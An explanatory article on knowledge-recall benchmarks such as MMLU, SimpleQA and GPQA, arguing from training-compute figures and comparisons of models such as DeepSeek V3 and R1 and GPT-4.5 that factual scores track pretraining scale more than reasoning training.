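# Knowledge-recall benchmarks: why scores follow pretraining scale more than reasoning training

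## What do knowledge benchmarks measure, and which stages of training could raise a score?

Knowledge benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, which researchers use to test language models' knowledge of the world. Some test almost nothing but recall of facts, such as dates, names, places or the number of a clause in a statute. Others resemble university exams, which require candidates to both remember facts and apply them. The result is usually a single percentage, which can rise for different reasons. A newer model may store more facts than an older one, work more carefully from the same facts, or guess where the older model declined to answer. Developers can influence each of these at a different stage of training, and the stages differ enormously in size.

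### The stages of training

A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a program multiplies and adds to turn text into a probability for every possible next token. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and averages about four characters of English. The model has no separate table of facts, so if it can name the capital of Mongolia without looking it up, that knowledge is somewhere in its parameters. Researchers call this parametric knowledge.

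Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, makes a convenient worked example because its developers released the data and the intermediate versions from every stage, which commercial companies rarely do. According to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the larger of its two sizes has 32 billion parameters and went through 5.5 trillion tokens of text in its first and longest stage. A standard approximation converts those two numbers into training compute, the count of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training requires:

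C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 counts the operations per parameter for each token, with roughly one multiplication and one addition to process the token and about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameter. For Olmo 3 this gives 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²), or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Olmo 3 is a dense model, meaning that every parameter is used for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model only some of them are, and N counts only these active parameters. The word "scale" is ambiguous because halving the parameters and doubling the text leaves C unchanged, but the two models would not necessarily learn the same things.

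That first stage is pretraining. The model receives a passage and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the training program then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes as having learned the distribution of language in a large body of text. The model learns facts as a by-product, because assigning high probability to "Ulaanbaatar" in the right places improves its predictions.

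Olmo 3 then went through two shorter stages. The first, midtraining, used about 100 billion tokens that the developers chose for mathematics, code and general-knowledge questions. The second used a further 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle at once. Ettinger and colleagues count both stages as part of building the base model. They also put worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for later training, so even a "base" model may have trained on a good deal of reasoning before its reasoning training starts.

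Post-training covers everything after that. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training program rewards the good ones. Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining the smaller Olmo 3 model and 45 billion for the family's post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1.

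Reasoning training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. It relies chiefly on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a program can check. For example, the model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem, the program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Olmo 3's attempts average more than 10,000 tokens. It puts post-training at about 97,000 GPU-hours for the reasoning version (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour) and 7,100 for the version that answers directly, compared with 1.12 million for their shared base model.

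Reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic was even smaller. The step that updates the parameters processed about 18.7 billion tokens, which by the 6ND formula comes to about a third of one per cent of the pretraining compute. That figure excludes generating the attempts, which took additional compute and used most of the energy. These proportions come from one open model of moderate size. Frontier companies seldom publish such a breakdown and may well devote a much larger share to reinforcement learning.

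Finally, thinking is the text that a model generates before its final answer. It is easy to confuse with reasoning training, but reasoning training changes the model's parameters, while thinking happens when someone uses the finished model and leaves them unchanged. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) separates the two by giving a reasoning model an empty thinking block, so that it answers immediately with the same parameters. Comparing these answers with the ones the model gives after thinking measures the effect of thinking. Measuring the effect of reasoning training requires comparing the model before and after that training.

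A model that answers without thinking may still have had reasoning training. For example, Morrison and colleagues explain that the direct-answer version of Olmo 3 had the same first round of fine-tuning on worked reasoning as the thinking version, because that round improved its mathematics and code.

### Stored answers and derivable answers

A model can give the founding year of a small provincial museum only if it can retrieve the year from its parameters, because reasoning from other facts can't establish whether the museum was founded in 1927 or 1931. It can, however, work out that 387 + 456 is 843 by applying a method, even if that sum never appeared in its training data.

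Kalai and colleagues treat birthdays as a typical example of facts that follow no pattern. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports the opposite failure, in which a model knows a rule but cannot apply it. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, could spell out the school mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations, but completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3.

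Most exam questions fall between these extremes and require both recall and reasoning. One medical question in Hendrycks and colleagues' test describes a man whose thyroid was removed because of cancer. The surgeon had to tie off several vessels on the left side of his neck, and his blood calcium is now low. The candidate has to identify which vessel the surgeon damaged. This requires knowing that the parathyroid glands behind the thyroid regulate calcium, that the inferior thyroid artery feeds them, and that this artery branches from the thyrocervical trunk. The candidate also has to connect these facts in the right order and notice that the normal albumin reading rules out a harmless explanation for the low calcium.

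Wrong answers also come from both missing knowledge and faulty reasoning. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) examined 120 wrong answers by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on a harder exam-style test. They attributed 39% to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to miscalculation.

Even tests of pure recall contain a few questions that also require reasoning. One question in a Google test of short facts asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which requires recalling two birth years and subtracting. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to count such questions in that test and found that 3.7% required reasoning and 7.3% required several steps. These figures are rough, since the classifier labelled the Watts question "no reasoning", but they leave little doubt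 that the test mostly measures recall.

### The tests

Most of the evidence comes from eight tests. MMLU, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and its designers meant it to measure knowledge acquired in pretraining. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor by Wang and colleagues, has 12,032 questions with up to ten options each, and more of them require reasoning. GPQA has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in an open-source library of tests, reports that experts with doctorates in the field score 65%. Most published GPQA scores refer to a 198-question subset called Diamond. AIME is a United States school mathematics competition run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Contestants have three hours for 15 problems, and each answer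 is a whole number from 0 to 999.

The other four rely wholly or partly on open answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned selection of 1,000 of these by Haas and colleagues. AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers 42 professional and academic topics and penalises wrong answers. Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 very hard questions, some multiple-choice and some open, gathered from experts in dozens of subjects.

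Two of these tests now have revised versions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions, half the original number, and warns against comparing its scores with the older ones. The same document covers HLE-Diamond, a refined edition of Humanity's Last Exam. Its 1,000 questions are split equally between knowledge and reasoning, so the test can yield a separate score for each.

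The same questions measure different things depending on whether the model can look up the answers. In a closed-book test, the model has no search engine, documents or other tools, so any fact in its answer must come from its parameters or the question. Jackson and colleagues run AA-Omniscience this way, Haas and colleagues designed SimpleQA Verified for closed-book testing, and Artificial Analysis also runs HLE-Diamond without tools.

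### From answers to scores

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. In a multiple-choice test, this includes lucky guesses. If a model can answer half the questions without guessing and picks at random among four options on the rest, its expected accuracy is 62.5%; with ten options, it is 55%. Options also let a model benefit from partial knowledge, because ruling out two of four raises its chance of guessing correctly to 50%. Open-ended questions remove most of this help, but they require a grader, usually another language model, to compare each response with the reference answer.

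Open answers also leave room for abstention, such as "I don't know". Graders therefore sort responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and AA-Omniscience adds a grade for partly correct answers. Results that OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives for two of the company's models on SimpleQA serve as a small example if one reads the percentages as a test of 100 questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
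|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Withheld | 52 | 1 |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 22% | 24% |
| Correct given attempted (correct ÷ answered) | 46% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate, wrong ÷ all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Hallucination rate, wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The last two rows show the hallucination rate under its two common definitions. OpenAI divides the wrong answers by all questions. Jackson and colleagues divide them by the total of wrong, partly correct and withheld answers, to show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it does not have the right one. The choice matters most for models that never abstain. A model with 95 correct answers and 5 wrong ones has a hallucination rate of 5% by OpenAI's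 formula and 100% by Jackson and colleagues' formula.

Several tests combine these measures into one number. The SimpleQA F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and correct given attempted, about 30 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24 for o4-mini. The Omniscience Index is the number of correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, which would give the two models −4 and −51. These rules penalize wrong answers differently. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses p points and an abstention scores zero, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds p/(1 + p). Under plain accuracy p is zero, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models guess when unsure. The Omniscience Index sets p at 1, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds one half.

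The wording of the prompt can affect how often a model guesses as much as the scoring rule does. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models for its *SimpleQA Verified* page using the questions without added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that "this is a guessing game, not a test", and abstentions have fallen from 15% on average to under 1%. Jackson and colleagues instead tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A difference in accuracy between two models, or between two versions of one model, may therefore reflect willingness to guess as well as knowledge.

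### The thesis

The thesis is that the scale of pretraining determines a model's knowledge and that reasoning training adds little to it. Scale here means the number of parameters and the amount and kind of text. Knowledge means the facts the model can produce in a closed-book test.

Either of the two parts could be wrong without the other. If models with similar pretraining differed widely on questions with stored answers, that would be evidence against the first. Evidence against the second would be reasoning training that raised accuracy on such questions with the same base model and rate of guessing. A higher score on mixed questions like the thyroid case would not show that either part is wrong, because better inference from the same facts could explain it.

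A model can encode a fact in its parameters without being able to recall it, that is, produce it when asked. Reasoning training, or thinking, might help the model recall facts that pretraining had stored but that it could not produce before. Such a gain would count against the second part even though the facts came from pretraining.

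## Why did scores on MMLU-style exams rise with pretraining compute and level off early?

MMLU scores rose from near chance to near expert level between 2020 and 2023. No developer had yet released a model with large-scale reasoning training, so reasoning training cannot explain the rise. Pretraining compute grew greatly over the same years and is the obvious candidate explanation, although developers also improved their data and fine-tuning methods.

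Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each of the 57 subjects has at least 100 test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 34.5% accuracy among online workers without special training and estimated 89.8% for experts. They based the expert estimate on the 95th-percentile score of real candidates where exam results existed, and on educated guesses elsewhere.

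Testers usually prompt the model with five solved questions from the same subject, followed by the new question. They take whichever of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The model writes no working, so it has to do any calculation internally.

### From chance to expert level

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored about 25% or 26%, no better than random guessing, while the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, lists the largest version's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 14 times that of the 13-billion-parameter version.

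*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reported that DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU. Three months later, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6%. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) explains that Chinchilla was built to test how best to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training text. Google's PaLM then scored 69.3%, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2024). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives PaLM's training compute as 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported a score of 86.4% but didn't give the model's parameter count or training compute.

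| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 67.6% |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.3% |
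| GPT-4 | March 2023 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | 86.4% |

Published figures for Gopher's training compute range from 5.5 to 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The highest, from Rae and colleagues, who trained the model, includes the compute used to calculate some results a second time to save memory.

In 2021, a panel of 73 forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023, but GPT-4 scored 23 points higher than that in March 2023. The leading models that followed scored around 90%, and scores largely stopped rising.

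Scores rose with compute, but not in proportion to it. Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher with the same compute, while PaLM scored only 1.7 points higher than Chinchilla with more than four times as much. The balance between model size and training data probably explains much of this. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* estimates that a model with 520 billion parameters should train on about 11 trillion tokens. PaLM, which was slightly larger, trained on less than a tenth of that.

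Chinchilla's advantage was more than exam technique, because it also beat Gopher on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with open answers. It scored 35.5% to Gopher's 28.2% when both had 64 solved examples in the prompt. Leakage could still explain part of the difference, since Chinchilla trained on over four times as much text, which was more likely to include the test questions. Chinchilla's developers considered leakage less of a worry for MMLU than for tests of predicting text.

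GPT-4 provides the most direct evidence that the score came from pretraining, because its base model scored 86.4% on MMLU. OpenAI also compared the base model with the version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. The two did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. But this was not reasoning training, so the comparison doesn't show what reasoning training would have added.

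### Which subjects gained most from scale

Rae and colleagues trained smaller versions of Gopher on the same text and for the same number of tokens, so only the number of parameters, and with it the compute, changed. The version with 7.1 billion parameters scored 29.5% on MMLU, barely above chance. The full model had about 50 times the compute and scored twice as much, but its gains differed greatly by subject:

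| Subject | 7.1 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 27.4% | 83.3% |
| World religions | 30.4% | 84.2% |
| High school US history | 27.9% | 78.9% |
| Global facts | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| High school physics | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| High school mathematics | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| Abstract algebra | 28.0% | 25.0% |

Rae and colleagues concluded that medicine, history, politics, religion and sociology gained most, and that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in certain kinds of mathematics and logic. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) classifies 34 of the test's subjects as knowledge-intensive and 22 as reasoning-intensive. By that classification, Gopher's gains average 40 points on the knowledge subjects and 17 on the reasoning subjects. The gap would be wider without biology and college medicine, which are on the reasoning list but require a great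 deal of memorised material and gained around 40 points each.

Chinchilla fits the same pattern. It beat Gopher in 51 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Each moral scenarios question involves judging two situations at once.

The score on a 100-question subject has a standard error of up to five points, so the drop in abstract algebra is not meaningful. The larger model may also have understood more algebra than its score shows, because it had to choose an answer immediately, without working through the problem. Not every knowledge subject improved much. "Global facts", which includes statistics on poverty in different countries, gained only seven points. Such figures appear less often in ordinary text than the tenets of a major religion, which may be why they were harder to learn.

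Rae and colleagues also gave Gopher and its smaller versions factual claims without any evidence and had them classify each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle. Larger models were better at telling supported claims from refuted ones, but hardly better at telling refuted claims from those that could not be settled. The researchers inferred that the larger models had simply stored more facts.

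### Fitting scores to compute

A straight line is a poor description of scores like these, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and a model without relevant knowledge stays near chance. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, build on earlier work by Owen and others that used an S-shaped curve. Rescale a score so that chance is 0 and a perfect paper is 1, and call the result k. Within one family of models, the curve is then

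log(k / (1 − k)) ≈ α + β log C

where C is training compute and α and β are constants for that family. The left side can grow without limit while k stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the left side. A model that scores 34% on MMLU would then score 62.5% with ten times the compute, 91% with a hundred times and just under 99% with a thousand times. The first two steps add about 29 points each and the third adds about 8, even though the underlying relationship has not changed. A plateau near the maximum score is therefore weak evidence that models have stopped learning.

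Ruan and colleagues collected results for 77 base models from 21 families on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. A single summary score, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within families that shared a training recipe, this score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation (R² above 0.9). Some families scored higher than others with the same compute.

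An R² of 0.9 is weak evidence here because many model families have only three to five sizes, and a line through so few points usually fits well if the scores all rise. R² also measures the fit to existing models, which is easier than forecasting new ones. Compute alone predicts scores less well across families. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same amount of compute but scored 7.6 points apart, so any curve based only on compute must miss at least one of them by at least 3.8 points. Ruan and colleagues gave each family its own constants to account for this, while Owen pooled models from different families despite such differences.

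This kind of fit also cannot establish what caused scores to rise. The larger models in a family have more parameters and are sometimes trained on more text, and newer families often use better text. Ruan and colleagues' summary score combines knowledge with mathematics and programming, so its rise could reflect any of the three. The Gopher family, in which only size varied, and the Chinchilla experiment, in which compute stayed fixed, are better evidence on cause. GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 come closer to separating the effects of pretraining and reasoning training, because the developers of each mainly scaled up one stage.

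### The early ceiling

Guessing makes early scores look better than they are. With four options, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest can expect a score of

s = k + (1 − k)/4

which rearranges to k = (4s − 1)/3. Gopher's 60% therefore implies that it knew about 47% of the answers. "Knew" is generous here, since partial knowledge also improves a guess.

Wrong answer keys work in the other direction, by marking good answers as wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a subset of MMLU whose questions researchers checked by hand, tracing them to their original sources where they could. They found that the proportion of errors was too large to ignore and that correcting the questions automatically was difficult. If a share e of the keys is wrong, a model that knows the true answer loses those questions, while a guesser still matches the key one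 time in four:

s = k(1 − e) + (1 − k)/4

A model with perfect knowledge would then score 1 − e. The last column of this table assumes, for the sake of illustration, that 6% of the keys are wrong:

| | MMLU score | Known, after correcting for guessing | Known, with 6% wrong keys as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | 25% | 27% |
| Gopher | 60.0% | 47% | 51% |
| Chinchilla | 67.6% | 57% | 62% |
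| PaLM | 69.3% | 59% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 82% | 89% |
| A later model at 90% | 90.0% | 87% | 94% |

On that assumption, a model at 90% can gain only four more points by answering correctly. It could exceed 94% only by matching wrong answers in the key, either because they were in its training data or because it had learned the same mistakes elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that MMLU scores varied by a similar amount, 4% to 5%, across 24 prompt styles. Small differences between models near 90% are therefore weak evidence of which one knows more.

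Models also reached the ceiling early partly because most MMLU questions come from standard courses, and thousands of textbooks, lecture notes and web pages cover the same content. In OpenAI's results on three sommelier theory exams, scores fell as the facts became more specialised. GPT-4 scored 92% on the introductory exam, 86% on the certified and 77% on the advanced, while GPT-3.5, its predecessor, scored 80%, 58% and 46%. GPT-3.5 was already close to GPT-4 on common wine knowledge, so a test with only introductory questions would have shown much less progress.

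Answer options also make the test easier, since recognising an answer is easier than producing it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able to use individual facts in different kinds of question during pretraining. When the model had already learned to use a fact in one kind of question, it could use that fact in multiple-choice questions by the expected time in 72.3% of cases, but in open questions in only 49.7%.

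The model became competent at open questions after 85,000 training steps, slightly earlier than at multiple choice, which took 99,000. A small model may therefore be able to answer some questions in open form and still score at chance on multiple choice because it cannot yet handle the lettered options. This could partly explain why three sizes of GPT-3 scored about 25%, and why scores then rose so steeply.

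### Practice on exam questions

If familiarity with the format matters, developers can raise MMLU scores by training on exam-style questions without teaching the model many new facts. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". It differs from contamination, in which the test's own questions enter the training data, and it breaks no rule, but it makes scores a less reliable guide to the scale of pretraining.

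In MMLU's first results, UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned on other question-answering sets, scored 48.9% with 11 billion parameters, five points more than GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smallest UnifiedQA, with 60 million parameters, reached 29.3%, while GPT-3 with 13 billion scored at chance. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that size was a key component but that fine-tuning also helped. Flan-PaLM, a fine-tuned version of PaLM, later reached 75.2%, about six points above the original.

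Small models trained a few years later differ just as widely. *OLMES* (2024), which proposes a standard for running such tests, reports MMLU scores between 31% and 34% for four models with about a billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B, with half as many parameters, scored 45.3%. More pretraining text, better text and more exam-like text could each explain the higher score, but the score alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

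Exam-like data can enter pretraining too. OpenAI included part of the GSM-8K training set, which consists of school math problems, in GPT-4's pretraining mix, and Olmo 3's developers put general-knowledge questions into its midtraining. A strong base-model score therefore does not prove that the model learned everything from ordinary prose.

Fine-tuning all models on the same exam questions before comparing them would remove much of this advantage, so their scores would better measure underlying knowledge and skill. Still, differences in exam practice seem too small to explain the whole rise in scores. Fine-tuning added about six points to PaLM's score, while increasing model size alone added 30 points in the Gopher family, whose models were all trained on the same text.

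### Step-by-step answers and MMLU-Pro

The other complication is that MMLU has always tested some reasoning as well as knowledge. If a reasoning-trained model gained ten points on the 22 reasoning-intensive subjects and nothing elsewhere, its average over the 57 subjects would rise by almost four points, even if it had learned no new facts.

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions, prompting them once to answer immediately and once to reason step by step (a "chain of thought", or CoT). They split the MMLU questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, a rough marker of mathematics. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from CoT on MMLU. On the other questions, accuracy was almost identical with either prompt.

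Their review of more than 100 earlier papers found a similar pattern. Step-by-step answers added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic reasoning, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories combined, they raised the average only from 56.1% to 56.8%. These results come from prompting, mostly of models without reasoning training of the current kind, so they don't show whether later models recall more when they think.

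MMLU-Pro puts more weight on reasoning than MMLU does. Wang and colleagues also removed trivial and faulty MMLU questions when they built it. Each question has up to ten options, so random guessing scores about 10% instead of 25%. Changing the prompt wording shifts scores by about 2%. GPT-4o, the best model at the test's launch in June 2024, scored 72.6%, or about 70% after the same correction for guessing.

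Wang and colleagues found that step-by-step answers clearly improved scores on MMLU-Pro, unlike on MMLU. Here too, Sprague and colleagues traced most of the gain to questions with equals signs. Because better reasoning can also raise MMLU-Pro scores, progress on the test is harder to credit to pretraining.

The harder test did not last long either. Artificial Analysis dropped it, along with a mathematics test and a programming test, from version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, a combined score for comparing models, at the start of 2026. VentureBeat described the change as part of a wider problem, with tests becoming obsolete almost as quickly as models improved. With the new set of tests, the top score fell from 73 to 50, and The Decoder described the results as less saturated.

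MMLU-Pro has not returned to the Artificial Analysis index. It is not among the tests that Artificial Analysis lists for version 4.3 or the nine that the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists for version 5.0. Both versions give 15% of the total weight to AA-Omniscience, which was added when MMLU-Pro was removed. Its questions are open-ended and specialized, so a model can't pick the right answer from a list or get far on textbook knowledge alone.

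## What happened when only pretraining or only reasoning training was scaled up?

In early 2025, two companies released models that differed from their earlier ones mainly in one stage of training. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model as its existing chat model, DeepSeek-V3. In February, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had far more pretraining than its predecessors and no reasoning training. Both companies published scores on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics.

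### One base model, two kinds of post-training

DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters (37 billion of them active), on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then made V3 from this base through conventional fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer process for making R1 from the same base. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of examples of long worked reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers. It used the resulting model to write new training examples, added V3's data on writing, factual questions and other subjects, then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the combined data. A last round of reinforcement learning covered general requests as well as reasoning.

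V3 and R1 had identical pretraining, so any difference between them must come from post-training, which included teaching R1 to think before answering.

| | V3 | R1 | Change in points | Share of V3's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | +40.6 | 67% |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9% | 84.0% | +8.1 | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | +12.4 | 30% |
| MMLU | 88.5% | 90.8% | +2.3 | 20% |
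| SimpleQA | 24.9% | 30.1% | +5.2 | 7% |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0% | 63.7% | −4.3 | errors rose by 13% |

The last column divides the gain by the points that V3 had missed. R1 gained more points on SimpleQA than on MMLU, but V3 had 75 points left to gain on SimpleQA and fewer than 12 on MMLU. R1 removed a smaller share of V3's errors on SimpleQA than on any of the exams. Its gain on AIME was about eight times its gain on SimpleQA in points, and about ten times as a share of V3's errors. The 20% for MMLU is probably too low, because some of the benchmark's answer keys are wrong. On MMLU-Redux, the hand-checked subset, R1 removed 35% of V3's errors.

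Leaked questions probably don't explain the AIME gain. The 2024 questions could have leaked, since V3-Base's training text runs to July 2024, some months after that year's contest, and DeepSeek's filter for copied questions could have missed paraphrases. But on a 15-problem paper from 2025, which neither model could have seen in pretraining, V3 solved 3.3 problems on average and R1 solved 11.3. R1 therefore made 68% fewer errors than V3, almost the same reduction as in 2024.

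DeepSeek says most of the improvement on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA came from questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. MMLU scores in the humanities and social sciences rose too, which surprised the developers. They suggested that long reasoning had helped R1 understand the questions. Better recall would also explain the rise, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

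Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese, is the only test in the table on which R1 did worse. When DeepSeek released R1, it said safety training had made the model refuse some questions, and that R1 would otherwise have scored over 70%. Results from intermediate versions partly support this explanation. In the final round of reinforcement learning, accuracy on Chinese SimpleQA fell from 66.9% to 63.7%, while accuracy on English SimpleQA rose from 24.9% to 30.1%. Because refusals count as failures, the drop is poor evidence that R1 lost facts.

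The rise on English SimpleQA fits the thesis less well. DeepSeek also made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to V3-Base without any fine-tuning examples. The rewards depended only on a correct final answer and the required format. R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which removed 74% of the errors, but its SimpleQA accuracy also rose, from the base model's 20.1% to 30.3%. That removed only 13% of the errors, but ten points is still a large gain on a recall test for a model trained to solve problems.

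The scores of R1's intermediate versions suggest where those points came from. SimpleQA accuracy was 17.8% after the first fine-tuning on worked reasoning, lower than the base model's, and 28.2% after reinforcement learning. A few thousand fine-tuning examples are unlikely to have erased so many facts, and practice on checkable problems is unlikely to have restored them. Most of the change probably reflects how readily each version answered, how well it followed the expected format and how well it recalled facts already stored during pretraining. DeepSeek's figures count only correct answers, so they can't be used to separate these effects.

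### More pretraining, no reasoning training

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as the company's largest model and an example of scaling "unsupervised learning", its name for the approach behind pretraining. OpenAI did not disclose the model's parameter count or compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimates that GPT-4.5's pretraining used about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-4's.

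GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, the older model that OpenAI used as its main comparison, answer without reasoning first. o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models. In the table below, percentages of errors removed are relative to GPT-4o.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA score | 38.2% | 62.5% | 47.0% | 15.0% |
| Errors removed | – | 39% | 14% | errors rose by 38% |
| GPQA score | 53.6% | 71.4% | 75.7% | 79.7% |
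| Errors removed | – | 38% | 48% | 56% |
| AIME 2024 score | 9.3% | 36.7% | 79.2% | 87.3% |
| Errors removed | – | 30% | 77% | 86% |

OpenAI's launch page omits o1 from its GPQA and AIME comparison. The o1 GPQA score here comes from *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public collection of test scripts and results, and the o1 AIME score comes from *DeepSeek-R1*, which quotes it from OpenAI. The o3-mini scores on both tests are for its highest reasoning setting.

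The reasoning models improved much more in mathematics than on SimpleQA, whether gains are measured in points or by the share of errors removed. o1 removed more than three-quarters of GPT-4o's errors in mathematics but only about a seventh of its errors on SimpleQA, and R1's gains over V3 were similar. GPT-4.5's gains were far more even. Its largest gain in points was on AIME (27.4, against 24.3 on SimpleQA and 17.8 on GPQA), but AIME came last by share of errors removed (30%, against 39% on SimpleQA). AIME 2024 had only 30 problems, so that difference could easily be chance. These results support the view that more pretraining adds factual knowledge, but not the stronger view that it adds nothing else, since the larger model also solved about four times as many competition problems without first writing out a long line of reasoning.

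A greater willingness to guess does not explain GPT-4.5's lead on SimpleQA. OpenAI reported accuracy and a hallucination rate, and for GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o the two add up to almost exactly 100%. If the hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by all questions, as it appears to be, both models answered nearly every question. o1 left about 9% unanswered. Even if it had answered all of those correctly, it would have reached only 56%, which is below GPT-4.5's score.

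o1's own gain over GPT-4o is less certain. OpenAI has not said whether they share a base model, so some of the difference might come from pretraining. The results in *simple-evals* also give o1 42.6% instead of 47%, while three versions of GPT-4o score between 38.8% and 40.1%. By those figures, o1 gained at most four points.

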